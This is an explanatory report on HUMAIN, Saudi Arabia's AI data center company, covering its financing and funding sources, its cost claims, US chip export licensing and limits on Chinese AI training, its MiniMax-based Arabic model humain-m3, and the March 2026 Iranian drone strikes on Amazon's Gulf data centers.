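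HUMAIN first secures a site and a power connection, then finds a customer willing to sign a contract for, say, fifteen years. Most importantly, the contract requires the customer to pay for the space even if it goes unused. HUMAIN takes the contract to a bank, which works out how much rent will be left each year after running costs and lends an amount that this rent can comfortably repay. The shareholders put in the rest. The bank releases the loan in stages during construction. Once the site is open, the rent goes first to running costs, then to the bank, and then to the shareholders.

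Here is how that might look for 100 megawatts. The interest rate and the bank's safety margin are invented.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Building cost, at $11.5 million per megawatt | $1,150 million |
| Shareholders' 30% | $345 million |
| Loan for the other 70% | $805 million |
| Yearly repayment over 15 years, at 7% interest | $88 million |
| Yearly rent after running costs, if the bank wants a 30% margin | $115 million |

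If customers signed up for only half of the space, the rent would be about $57 million, which doesn't cover the repayment. The bank would then lend much less or ask the shareholders to guarantee the loan. A fifteen-year promise to rent is also worth little to the bank if it comes from a startup that may fail within three. If the war led the bank to charge 9% interest, HUMAIN would need $130 million a year from the same building, 13% more.

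Amin said in September that he was "getting close" to his goal of raising 30% of the money from shareholders and 70% from outside sources. For buildings alone, that would mean $10 billion to $11 billion from PIF and Aramco and $23 billion to $25 billion from others. The split is not unusual for infrastructure. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which Hancock cites, estimates that if companies deliver about half of the capacity they have announced, AI and cloud expansion across Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it as debt. HUMAIN's buildings alone would account for most of that $42 billion.

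### Paid, signed and planned

| Source of money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aramco | About $2.6 billion in cash | Deal closed, with payment during 2026 |
| Blackstone and AirTrunk | About $3 billion | Signed, no known payment |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Signed, amount drawn undisclosed |
| Data center fund | $2.5 billion | Planned |
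| Loans arranged with Goldman Sachs | At least $5.3 billion | Planned |
| Stock market listing | Undisclosed | Planned by 2029 |

Funding that has been paid or signed for totals about $6.3 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of the buildings. Planned funding could more than double that total, though the planned sums may overlap.

**Aramco** is the most certain source of funding on the list. Its money covers about a quarter of what the two shareholders would have to contribute under Amin's 30% rule. Aramco also expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure in its industrial operations, so it should become a customer.

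Amin said that Blackstone had "committed to put $3 billion" into HUMAIN's plans, which probably overstates Blackstone's contribution. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) described $3 billion as the initial investment in a partnership between HUMAIN and AirTrunk, which Blackstone owns together with Canada's public pension investor. That sum may well be the cost of the whole first campus, with HUMAIN and banks paying part of it. At Amin's rate, $3 billion would buy about 260 megawatts.

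**The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra).** Infra is a state lender chaired by the economy minister. On 8 November it signed two loan agreements with HUMAIN, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). One is the GPU loan of up to $293 million. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt of data centers, forty times the capacity that Infra is helping to fill with chips. Nexithon Technologies considers building the grid connections first sensible because the equipment takes so long to arrive, but warns that the state will be left with idle power lines if tenants come late.

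The loans grew out of a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion to finance 250 megawatts of capacity, which HUMAIN and Infra announced in Davos in January (City AM's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026)). More than half of the money is now under contract, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the 250 megawatts.

Infra's lending rules may also be looser than a commercial bank's. By the time a loan is final, customers must have contracted for at least half of the capacity or be in "advanced negotiation" for it, so a project could qualify with no signed customers.

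In September, unnamed people told Bloomberg that HUMAIN planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data center fund, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of the story. The fund would pay for the 250 megawatts of capacity that MIS is building, which could later grow to a gigawatt. The $2.5 billion is only slightly more than the MIS contract, which is another sign that chips are a separate expense. BSF Capital, a Saudi investment bank, would manage the fund and could start looking for investors once the market regulator approved it, which was expected to take two or three months. Neither the regulator nor HUMAIN appears to have announced an approval.

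HUMAIN hired Goldman Sachs in the spring to advise on financing 2 gigawatts of data centers and GPUs, mostly or entirely around Riyadh, according to Federico Maccioni of Reuters. His sources gave a figure of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion). Two gigawatts of data centers would cost more than $22 billion even without chips, so this must be a first portion of the financing.

*HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that Amin has begun hiring a team to prepare HUMAIN for a stock market listing. A listing could raise a lot of money, but if it happens in 2029, HUMAIN must already have paid for most of the capacity it wants in 2030. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal similarly told Hancock that investors would be buying into a company "mid-construction". The proceeds would be more useful for repaying earlier loans, or for the further 3 gigawatts planned by 2034.

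### PIF's restraint and the venture fund

A few years ago, PIF might have paid for all of this itself. It has since faced what Martin calls a cash squeeze and falling returns, and has scaled back some of its giga-projects, which are enormous developments such as Neom. It is therefore pushing the companies it created to find money elsewhere.

The Infra loans satisfy that demand only in a narrow sense, because they reduce the money HUMAIN needs from PIF but come from another Saudi state institution. If HUMAIN counts them as third-party money, it could reach its 70% target while the Saudi government still carries much of the risk.

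This makes the venture fund harder to pay for. The fund's $10 billion is about what PIF and Aramco would have to contribute to all 3 gigawatts of buildings under the 30% rule. A venture fund also has no tenants' contracts to borrow against.

HUMAIN has one asset it could sell to raise venture money, its SpaceX shares. They are worth an estimated $4 billion, and HUMAIN may be free to sell all of them from around 8 December. The proceeds would cover 40% of a $10 billion fund without a new request to PIF. But if HUMAIN used the $4 billion as the shareholders' 30% of data center construction costs, it would support more than $13 billion of construction, enough for over a gigawatt.

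Outside investors are the other likely source of money for the venture fund. Amin told Semafor in August 2025 that HUMAIN was considering bringing them into the venture arm, but that "the timing has to be right". More than a year later, he is asking many of the same kinds of investors to fund data centers, which are easier to pitch because they earn rent. That makes the venture fund more likely to start small.

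The best argument for investing scarce money in startups is that they can become offtakers, customers that commit to buying data center capacity. If a $50 million investment brings in a fifteen-year tenant whose credit a bank will accept, it may make more construction possible than spending the same $50 million directly on building. Few startups, however, have strong enough finances to satisfy a bank.

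### Is the capacity sold before it opens?

"My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed," Amin told Martin. A year earlier, he had made a stronger claim to Semafor, saying HUMAIN had sold out both its existing data centers and those under construction.

Oxagon doesn't fit the stronger version. Construction had begun there by 1 September 2026, but HUMAIN didn't announce the site's first customer, Nebius, until 22 October. That preliminary agreement covers at most half of the first phase, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Unless HUMAIN has an unnamed customer, the other half was still unsold at that point. The newer wording could still prove true, because the site won't open until late 2027.

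The Nvidia order is similar. The National reported that HUMAIN has set aside 50 of its 84 megawatts for the unnamed American customer. HUMAIN described the expansion as widening access for businesses and developers. The other 34 megawatts are presumably for its own cloud service, where customers rent chips as they need them. Even a large number of these customers would not count as offtakers, because they can leave at any time. The same is true of the users in more than 130 countries whom Semafor mentioned in 2025, when only about 1% of HUMAIN's AI processing customers were Saudi. Those users were good evidence of foreign interest, but no bank would lend much on the strength of their business.

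Amin also said that he could build faster but was balancing construction against signed revenue. This is prudent, but a company that builds only what it has sold will always be sold out, so selling out is weaker evidence of demand than it seems. The amount sold is a better measure, and the publicly known contracts fall far short of 3 gigawatts.

### Does compute in Saudi Arabia cost 30% less?

The 30% figure began as a promise that Amin and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made in June 2025, when their joint venture had no data centers. They committed to making the venture's total cost of ownership, which covers owning and running the machines over their lifetime, 30% lower than any competitor's, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025). In Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, Amin gave a range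 of 20% to 30% and attributed it to plentiful cheap power.

Cheap power can't do that much by itself, because chips are the largest cost. Suppose a rival pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and HUMAIN pays 4. For each megawatt, both spend $11.5 million on a building they pay off over 15 years and $12 million on chips they pay off over five. Cooling and other equipment use another 0.4 megawatts for each megawatt of computing, the most Infra's efficiency target allows. The rival pays 10% interest.

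| Yearly cost per megawatt | Rival | HUMAIN with cheap power | HUMAIN with cheap power and 5% interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building | $1.51 million | $1.51 million | $1.11 million |
| Chips | $3.17 million | $3.17 million | $2.77 million |
| Electricity | $0.98 million | $0.49 million | $0.49 million |
| Total | $5.66 million | $5.17 million | $4.37 million |
| Saving | – | 9% | 23% |

Halving the price of electricity saves 9%, and even free electricity would save only 17%. Cheap borrowing helps more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis also saw the cost of capital as the Gulf's huge advantage over American hyperscalers. With both cheap electricity and cheap borrowing, HUMAIN's savings fall within Amin's range of 20% to 30%, so his claim isn't absurd.

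But HUMAIN could lose its cheap capital as it replaces state money with outside money. A foreign bank lending for a data center in a region at war will want more than 5%. If HUMAIN's interest rate rose to the rival's 10%, its savings would fall back to 9%. The state could keep the price low for customers by accepting a poor return, but outside shareholders wouldn't be happy with that.

HUMAIN appears not to have published a comparison of actual bills. Until it does, the 30% saving is best read as a sales target. A customer who rents both the building and the chips seems more likely to save 10% to 20%.

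### Has the war slowed demand?

Amin says it hasn't, and some evidence supports him. HUMAIN signed Nebius and the unnamed American customer in October, seven months after drones hit Amazon's data centers in the region, and told Bloomberg that its timetable was on track. Fortune reports that the Emirati company Khazna is also still developing its large campus in Abu Dhabi.

The timetable is the weaker part of the case because the sites Amin promised for the second quarter of 2026 were delayed. The war is one possible cause, but HUMAIN also had to wait for American permission to import chips, and new construction companies often underestimate how long projects take.

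Nobody outside HUMAIN can count the customers who considered Saudi Arabia but chose Texas or Norway instead. Compute is so scarce worldwide that HUMAIN could lose many of these customers and still fill its small capacity. Maccioni and Hancock both reported that the war had made investment or long-term contracts less certain, but neither named a customer who had pulled out.

The war may affect the terms of HUMAIN's contracts more than their number. A customer worried about drones can still sign but ask for a lower rent, a shorter commitment, or the right to leave if an attack shuts the site. HUMAIN could then truthfully report strong demand but still struggle to borrow, because banks lend against rent they can be sure of. The final Nebius contract, if the two companies sign one, will be a good test of whether the war has changed the terms. A fifteen-year contract for fifty megawatts with no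 easy exit would support a large loan, but a much smaller one if a clause ended the contract after an attack.

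## The US chip agreement and its limits on Chinese AI

A customer who signs a fifteen-year contract with HUMAIN has to trust that the company will keep getting chips. HUMAIN buys its chips from American designers, and American rules require a license to send the most advanced ones to Saudi Arabia. If Washington stopped granting licenses, HUMAIN could keep running the chips it already had, but it could not equip new data centers for startups or other customers.

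### Which chips need a license

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. It rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled category. Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than its Blackwell chips, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores around 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

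The rules require a license to export such a chip anywhere, but BIS enforces this only for some groups of countries, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). These groups include D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and D:4, which covers countries where BIS worries about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia. BIS makes an exception for countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, which consist mostly of American allies and partners.

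According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, wherever those subsidiaries operate. A Chinese AI developer therefore can't avoid the rules by buying chips through a subsidiary in Riyadh. It could still try to rent chips that someone else has imported, so American officials care about HUMAIN's customers as well as its purchases.

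### What HUMAIN may buy

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025) reports that the partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, Saudi skills, and investment between the two countries. The joint statement, as Argaam reported it, contains no quantities and no rules about China.

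The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit has one sentence about the AI memorandum, promising Saudi access to American systems and protection of US technology "from foreign influence". Most of the document is about other deals, including F-35 fighter jets and a Saudi promise to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. Being part of this larger bargain probably gives HUMAIN some protection, because neither government would want to reopen all of it over one shipment of chips. But an unrelated quarrel could also hold up HUMAIN's licenses.

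The Commerce Department gave the actual permission that same week. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, HUMAIN and G42, the Emirati AI company, could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. The limit applies to each company separately, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The word "equivalent" suggests a limit on computing power, so HUMAIN could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips.

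Consultant Mohammed Soliman wrote in a memo for the Middle East Institute (2026) that a gigawatt of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 35,000 chips allowed under HUMAIN's license would fill 70 megawatts. They would fill about 110 megawatts at the rate in HUMAIN's October order from Nvidia, which has fewer chips per megawatt. Both figures are less than 4% of the 3 gigawatts that Amin says HUMAIN is building toward. The October order, for about 27,000 GPUs, would use more than three-quarters of the license limit if BIS counts it against that limit.

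Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department has not published. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals. Such rules usually cover who can enter the building, how the operator checks its customers, and how it accounts for each chip. Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements and a delivery timetable, because AI chips lose much of their value during paperwork delays.

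### Amin's confidence and the formal position

Amin told Martin that he saw no "obstacles or issues" in getting chips, and that the agreement gives HUMAIN access to all the semiconductors its plans require. No published document confirms that access. HUMAIN's known license covers a small part of what it needs, and neither the company nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a larger one.

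Amin may still be right about how officials will treat future applications. The record since November 2025 is fairly encouraging, as AMD's systems have reached Saudi Arabia and Nvidia has accepted another order. But HUMAIN has announced much bigger projects. According to Kahn, it agreed with Amazon and Nvidia to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, more than four times the number in its license. That project will need more licenses, though Amazon might apply for some of them itself.

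Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that turmoil at Nvidia threatened to complicate the Gulf's AI plans after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR. HUMAIN can protect itself against trouble at Nvidia by also buying from AMD and Qualcomm, but BIS controls any American chip above its thresholds, whoever designed it.

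### How G42 gained easier access

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from Country Group D:4 to A:5. BIS still requires a license for AI chips in the UAE unless the buyer and all the users are on an approved list, as Latham & Watkins stressed. Hancock described the A:5 designation as allowing G42 to buy advanced chips without a license until 2027. G42 can do so, but the designation alone would not have been enough.

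The list includes the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the two must become American companies by then or apply again. BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's own export controls and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

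Saudi Arabia has no A:5 designation, and getting one on the UAE's terms might not help HUMAIN much. The UAE's exemption covers its government agencies but not its state-owned companies, so BIS would have to approve HUMAIN by name.

The upgrade also affects HUMAIN's customers. Musk's xAI can now bring chips into the UAE without a license, but anyone exporting chips for its planned 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia still needs one. This gives American companies another reason to choose the UAE over Saudi Arabia, which HUMAIN has to offset with lower prices or faster construction.

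### Would American investors help?

Soliman thinks HUMAIN is seeking outside money partly to keep its access to chips. He told Hancock that G42 and HUMAIN can keep that access through outside capital, and possibly American majority ownership, and that HUMAIN is preparing for a "G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

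The July rule supports his view, since BIS explicitly offers G42 a way to keep its exemption by becoming American. American courts can also reach an American owner's staff and assets, which gives officials more power to punish a broken promise.

But G42's earlier experience suggests that a minority stake achieves much less. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, partly to resolve American worries about its links to China. According to Kahn, both companies then complained that the Commerce Department was slow to approve chips.

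HUMAIN would find an American majority hard to accept because PIF would have to give up control of a business that the state created to build a national industry. A New York listing or a few foreign investors in a data center fund would bring in money and scrutiny without making HUMAIN American. Either might persuade officials to approve HUMAIN's applications faster, but the company would still have to apply.

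### The line between training and inference

Amin says the agreement with Washington lets HUMAIN run Chinese open-weight models but bars it from letting the developers of China's most advanced models train on its chips. He told Martin that running the models was acceptable because HUMAIN was "not furnishing a training cluster" to those developers. The published descriptions of the agreement contain no such rule, so his account is the only public evidence for it.

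It makes some sense to distinguish between training Chinese models on HUMAIN's chips and running finished ones. A Chinese laboratory that trains on the chips gets a better model, which it can take back to China and use for anything, including military work. When HUMAIN runs a finished Chinese model for a Saudi bank, the laboratory gains a user and perhaps a fee, but its model doesn't improve, and the bank's data can stay in Saudi Arabia.

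American policy has since moved in the same direction. The Commerce Department finalized a new AI export rule in November 2026, as Combs reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes rules that limit China's use of American chips to train models, including remotely through data centers abroad. Because the rules target training, running finished Chinese models is probably still allowed. HUMAIN's competitors in other countries should now face a similar limit, so Amin's promise loses him less business than it might have.

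Checking that HUMAIN keeps the promise is harder, because the same GPUs can do both training and inference. The safest arrangement is to sell inference through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests and receive answers without controlling the machine. Amin says HUMAIN is expanding these sales. A customer who rents whole servers can run anything on them, so HUMAIN would have to watch for signs of training, such as thousands of chips constantly exchanging data for weeks.

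Even API access could help a Chinese laboratory train a model. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the model produces many answers to a problem, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computation. The laboratory could in principle buy millions of answers from a model on HUMAIN's servers and do the remaining training in Shanghai. HUMAIN could catch this by checking who its large customers are, but a rule that banned only "training" would not clearly forbid it.

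Critics can also point out that Washington is inconsistent about Chinese AI training. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, BIS relaxed its review of license applications to sell H200 chips to China itself, alongside a 25% tariff on those chips. Defenders could answer that the H200 is older and far less powerful than the Blackwell chips covered by HUMAIN's license.

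### Who trained humain-m3, and where?

HUMAIN presented its second Arabic model, humain-m3, on 3 September 2026, the same day Martin published Amin's remarks about Chinese laboratories. In the headline of its announcement, HUMAIN (2026) credits the Chinese company MiniMax with developing the model. GDN Online reports that HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it.

Humain-m3 is a version of MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model that MiniMax released in June, with further training on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. It has 428 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese article *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*. The title calls Saudi Arabia a "national-level" customer.

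Neither company appears to have disclosed where the Arabic training took place, and the location can't be inferred from the size of the job. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²³ operations for 23 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens. A thousand H200s running at 40% of their top speed would finish in about four days. MiniMax could have found that many chips in several countries, and HUMAIN used about 4,000 GPUs for its own model, ALLaM.

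| Who did the Arabic training, and where | Does it fit Amin's line? |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax, outside HUMAIN's data centers | Yes. HUMAIN only runs the finished model. |
| HUMAIN's engineers, on HUMAIN's chips | Probably. No Chinese laboratory used the chips, though a Chinese model improved on them. |
| MiniMax, on HUMAIN's chips | No, on a plain reading. HUMAIN could argue that an Arabic model made to order isn't a Chinese frontier model. |

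The first possibility is the most likely. "Delivered by MiniMax" suggests that MiniMax did the work, and Amin would have taken a large risk by telling a journalist that HUMAIN provides "only" inference if MiniMax had just trained a model on HUMAIN's chips. This conclusion rests on wording, however, and BIS can check it much more easily than the public can.

The question will come up again because, according to Middle East AI News, HUMAIN plans to publish the model's parameters after safety training and fine-tuning. If MiniMax does that training on Saudi servers, it will be training a model in Saudi Arabia, even if the job is small.

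American officials do not appear to have commented publicly on humain-m3. Kahn reported that some security experts were already uneasy about HUMAIN in 2025, because Saudi Arabia has agreements with China to transfer defense technology and Aramco spoke openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Aramco has since become HUMAIN's second owner.

A different objection is commercial. Soliman argued in the memo that the chip approvals would keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack". But humain-m3 is built on a Chinese model, even if it runs on American chips. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst quoted by Liu in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026), welcomed the deal because a Chinese company had supplied the foundation for another country's AI. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) interpreted the deal as a sign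 that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

### A "Switzerland for open models"

Amin wants to offer both countries' models. He told Martin that HUMAIN should be a marketplace, "a Switzerland for open models", where customers can pick from models that HUMAIN runs on its own servers. HUMAIN's recent partners already include MiniMax from China, Reflection AI from the US and Mistral from France.

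The partnerships are also meant to make up for what HUMAIN lacks. Amin conceded that building a leading model takes experienced researchers and far more compute than the 4,000 GPUs used for ALLaM. He said OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. Reflection is to teach HUMAIN's engineers how to improve ALLaM. HUMAIN also plans a joint sales strategy with Mistral for regulated industries in Saudi Arabia, whose companies often want to keep control of both their data and their models.

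Martin also asked about a recent scare, when the United States temporarily cut off access to some American models. Martin didn't name them, but the best-known case was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic released it in June 2026, suspended access days later under a US export-control directive, and restored access worldwide in July. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but even that would have been a serious problem for a ministry or bank that had built a service on the model.

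Amin answered that open-weight models guarantee sovereignty in the short term. Nobody can switch off a model whose parameters are on HUMAIN's own disks. Other governments seem to reason similarly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to Wallstreetcn. The number of these projects that train a local model on an open-weight base had more than doubled since late 2024.

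A downloaded model becomes outdated, and its developer can stop publishing new versions. The test results for humain-m3 suggest that HUMAIN could cope with this. The model averaged 89.4% across seven Arabic tests that HUMAIN reported, compared with about 87.3% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. MiniMax's original model scored 80.3%, so the Arabic training accounts for the whole lead. HUMAIN could commission the same training for a French or American model if it lost access to Chinese ones.

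HUMAIN has no similar fallback for chips. If relations with Washington worsened, its existing GPUs would keep working for some years, but its expansion to 3 gigawatts would stop much sooner. The marketplace is also less neutral than Amin's comparison suggests, because Chinese laboratories, unlike American developers, are not allowed to train on HUMAIN's chips. If the Commerce Department made dropping Chinese models a condition of the next license, HUMAIN would almost certainly comply.

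## The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026

A U.S. license lets HUMAIN install American chips, but the war in the region puts them at risk. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which rates the reliability of data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In September, AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data.

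### The strikes and the damage

The war had begun the day before, on 28 February, when the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes on Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states allied with Washington. Its targets in the Gulf included airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

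On Sunday, 1 March, AWS wrote that falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its UAE data centers, but did not mention drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Late on Monday it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and landed near the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). AWS attributed all the damage to drones, although the headline of 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* refers to missile strikes.

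The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. In some cases, water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment. Fire crews also shut off both the outside power and the backup generators while they worked, The Record reported. As a result, undamaged machines also stopped running.

About 60 AWS services had problems, including those that rent out servers, store files and run databases. Several large UAE banks reported disruptions, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. So did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data management company Snowflake, and Careem, a ride and food delivery app.

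### Why three zones were not enough

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones are separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the rest. Fast links between them let customers keep the same data in several zones.

AWS designed its UAE region, which has three zones, to survive the loss of one, but the strikes disabled two. As a hypothetical example, if each zone normally handled 60 units of work and had room for 90, two zones could handle all 180 units after the third failed. If two zones failed, the last one could handle only half.

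Many databases keep three copies of the data and accept a change only once two of them have recorded it. Without this rule, two copies that had lost contact with each other might record different balances for the same bank account. When only one copy is left, such a database stops accepting changes, even if that copy is undamaged.

The design works well against ordinary accidents because they seldom happen in two zones at once. Suppose each zone has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are unrelated. The chance that at least two of the three zones fail in the same year is then about 1 in 3,400, and the chance that they fail on the same day is far smaller. This calculation doesn't hold in a war, because one side can choose to disable several zones on the same day.

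AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain affected several availability zones and was more than its services, even those that use multiple zones, were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In early March, AWS had reported problems in only one Bahrain zone. Either later attacks caused more damage there, or AWS found more damage after the first few days.

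### Which customers kept working

How a customer fared depended mostly on whether it had a copy of its systems outside the Gulf. AWS leaves customers to arrange such copies themselves (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

| Where the customer kept its systems and data | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Running in the Gulf and in another region at the same time | It could send its users to the other region and stay online |
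| Running in the Gulf, with backups in another region | It went offline if the strikes stopped its servers, then could rebuild from the backups |
| Only in the UAE, spread over several zones | Services failed or slowed, but the customer could copy out any data that remained accessible |
| Only in the worse-hit UAE zone, or only in Bahrain | AWS cannot restore the data |

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes an AWS statement that "most customers" had resumed operations in other regions by September. They had either restored backups or copied data they could still reach. That is a fairly good outcome for an attack on this scale, but AWS did not say how many customers that was, how long they were offline or how much they lost.

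### What it costs to move abroad

404 Media reported that AWS advised customers to restore their backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". Even a well-prepared company needs time to do this. Copying 100 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours. The move takes longer if many other customers are leaving the same region or if the destination is short of available servers.

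The company's users may then notice a delay. Dubai is roughly 4,800 kilometers from Frankfurt, and light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a request and its answer take at least 48 milliseconds, and longer in practice because real cables don't follow the shortest route. A customer who opens a banking app won't mind a tenth of a second. But if the bank moves only its database to Frankfurt and leaves the app in Dubai, one payment might require twenty exchanges between them, which adds two seconds.

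A company that keeps a full duplicate of its system running abroad roughly doubles its server bill. Storing only backups there is much cheaper, but the company will be offline while it rebuilds. Christian expects many businesses to pay for the full duplicate from now on, and to consider the risk of war when they choose a cloud region. Previously they mostly considered speed, price and regulation.

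The law can be a bigger obstacle than any of this, because many government agencies, banks and hospitals have to keep their data inside the country. According to Christian, these customers could not legally restore their services abroad and had to wait for the local sites. They now must risk either their data in a war or a fine for storing a copy in London or Frankfurt. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups.

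The rules that push Saudi banks toward HUMAIN's machines also prevent those banks from keeping backup copies of their data outside the war zone. HUMAIN's planned sites are far apart, with Riyadh more than 1,000 kilometers from Neom, so a bank could store copies in two distant parts of the kingdom, but both would still be in a country that Iran and its allies have attacked.

Companies that train AI models have an easier choice, because they are often free to store saved copies of a model in another country. To continue the training, they would still need other chips, which could be hard to find during a shortage.

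### What AWS could not recover

On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced after an assessment that it could not restore customer data stored only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still trying to recover data from the other damaged UAE zone and from region-wide services. Markovic (2026) called the loss permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

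AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would provide an update "in the coming months". Tom's Hardware noted in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that AWS gave no date for reopening. The headline's "abandon" is a little strong, since AWS also said it remained committed to its customers in both countries. By early December, AWS appears not to have announced that either region was fully restored.

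The length of the outage is unusual for a cloud company. Large providers commonly promise 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Some of AWS's Gulf customers waited 198 days to learn that their data was lost. Cloud contracts usually excuse the provider for outages caused by events beyond its control, such as war, so these customers probably bear most of the cost.

Amazon can absorb its losses. It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, according to Haranas. It can also keep customers by offering them servers on other continents. HUMAIN, however, has most of its capacity and plans in one country. If an attack closed its main site, it would have much less to offer customers and might lose the building and the rent meant to repay the bank.

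### Iran's reasons and its later threats

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that the Guards chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there.

AWS declined to comment on that claim. Sean Gorman, a technology executive and US Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the government's more sensitive systems run in US-only facilities. He acknowledged that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other data not used in operations. The Guards may therefore have been partly right about what was in the building, but no public evidence shows that the attack hindered American forces.

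The stated reason may also not be the only one. Iran was attacking airports and hotels during the same days, and an outage at three large banks puts pressure on a Gulf government even if the military doesn't use the servers. The strikes are unlikely to have been accidental, because drones directly hit two separate sites of the same company.

Iran later threatened other technology sites with American links, including Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. Iran does not appear to have struck the project since, and G42's data center company, Khazna, has continued to develop the campus. But even a threat that is never carried out can do commercial damage, because a bank has to consider it before making a fifteen-year loan.

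There were also reports of a strike on an Oracle site, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the attack on AWS. Amazon confirmed its damage within two days, well-known customers went offline, and AWS later admitted that data was lost. Oracle does not appear to have confirmed any damage, and no comparable outage among its customers seems to be publicly known. Without a confirmation or an outage, the reports do not establish a second successful attack on an American cloud company.

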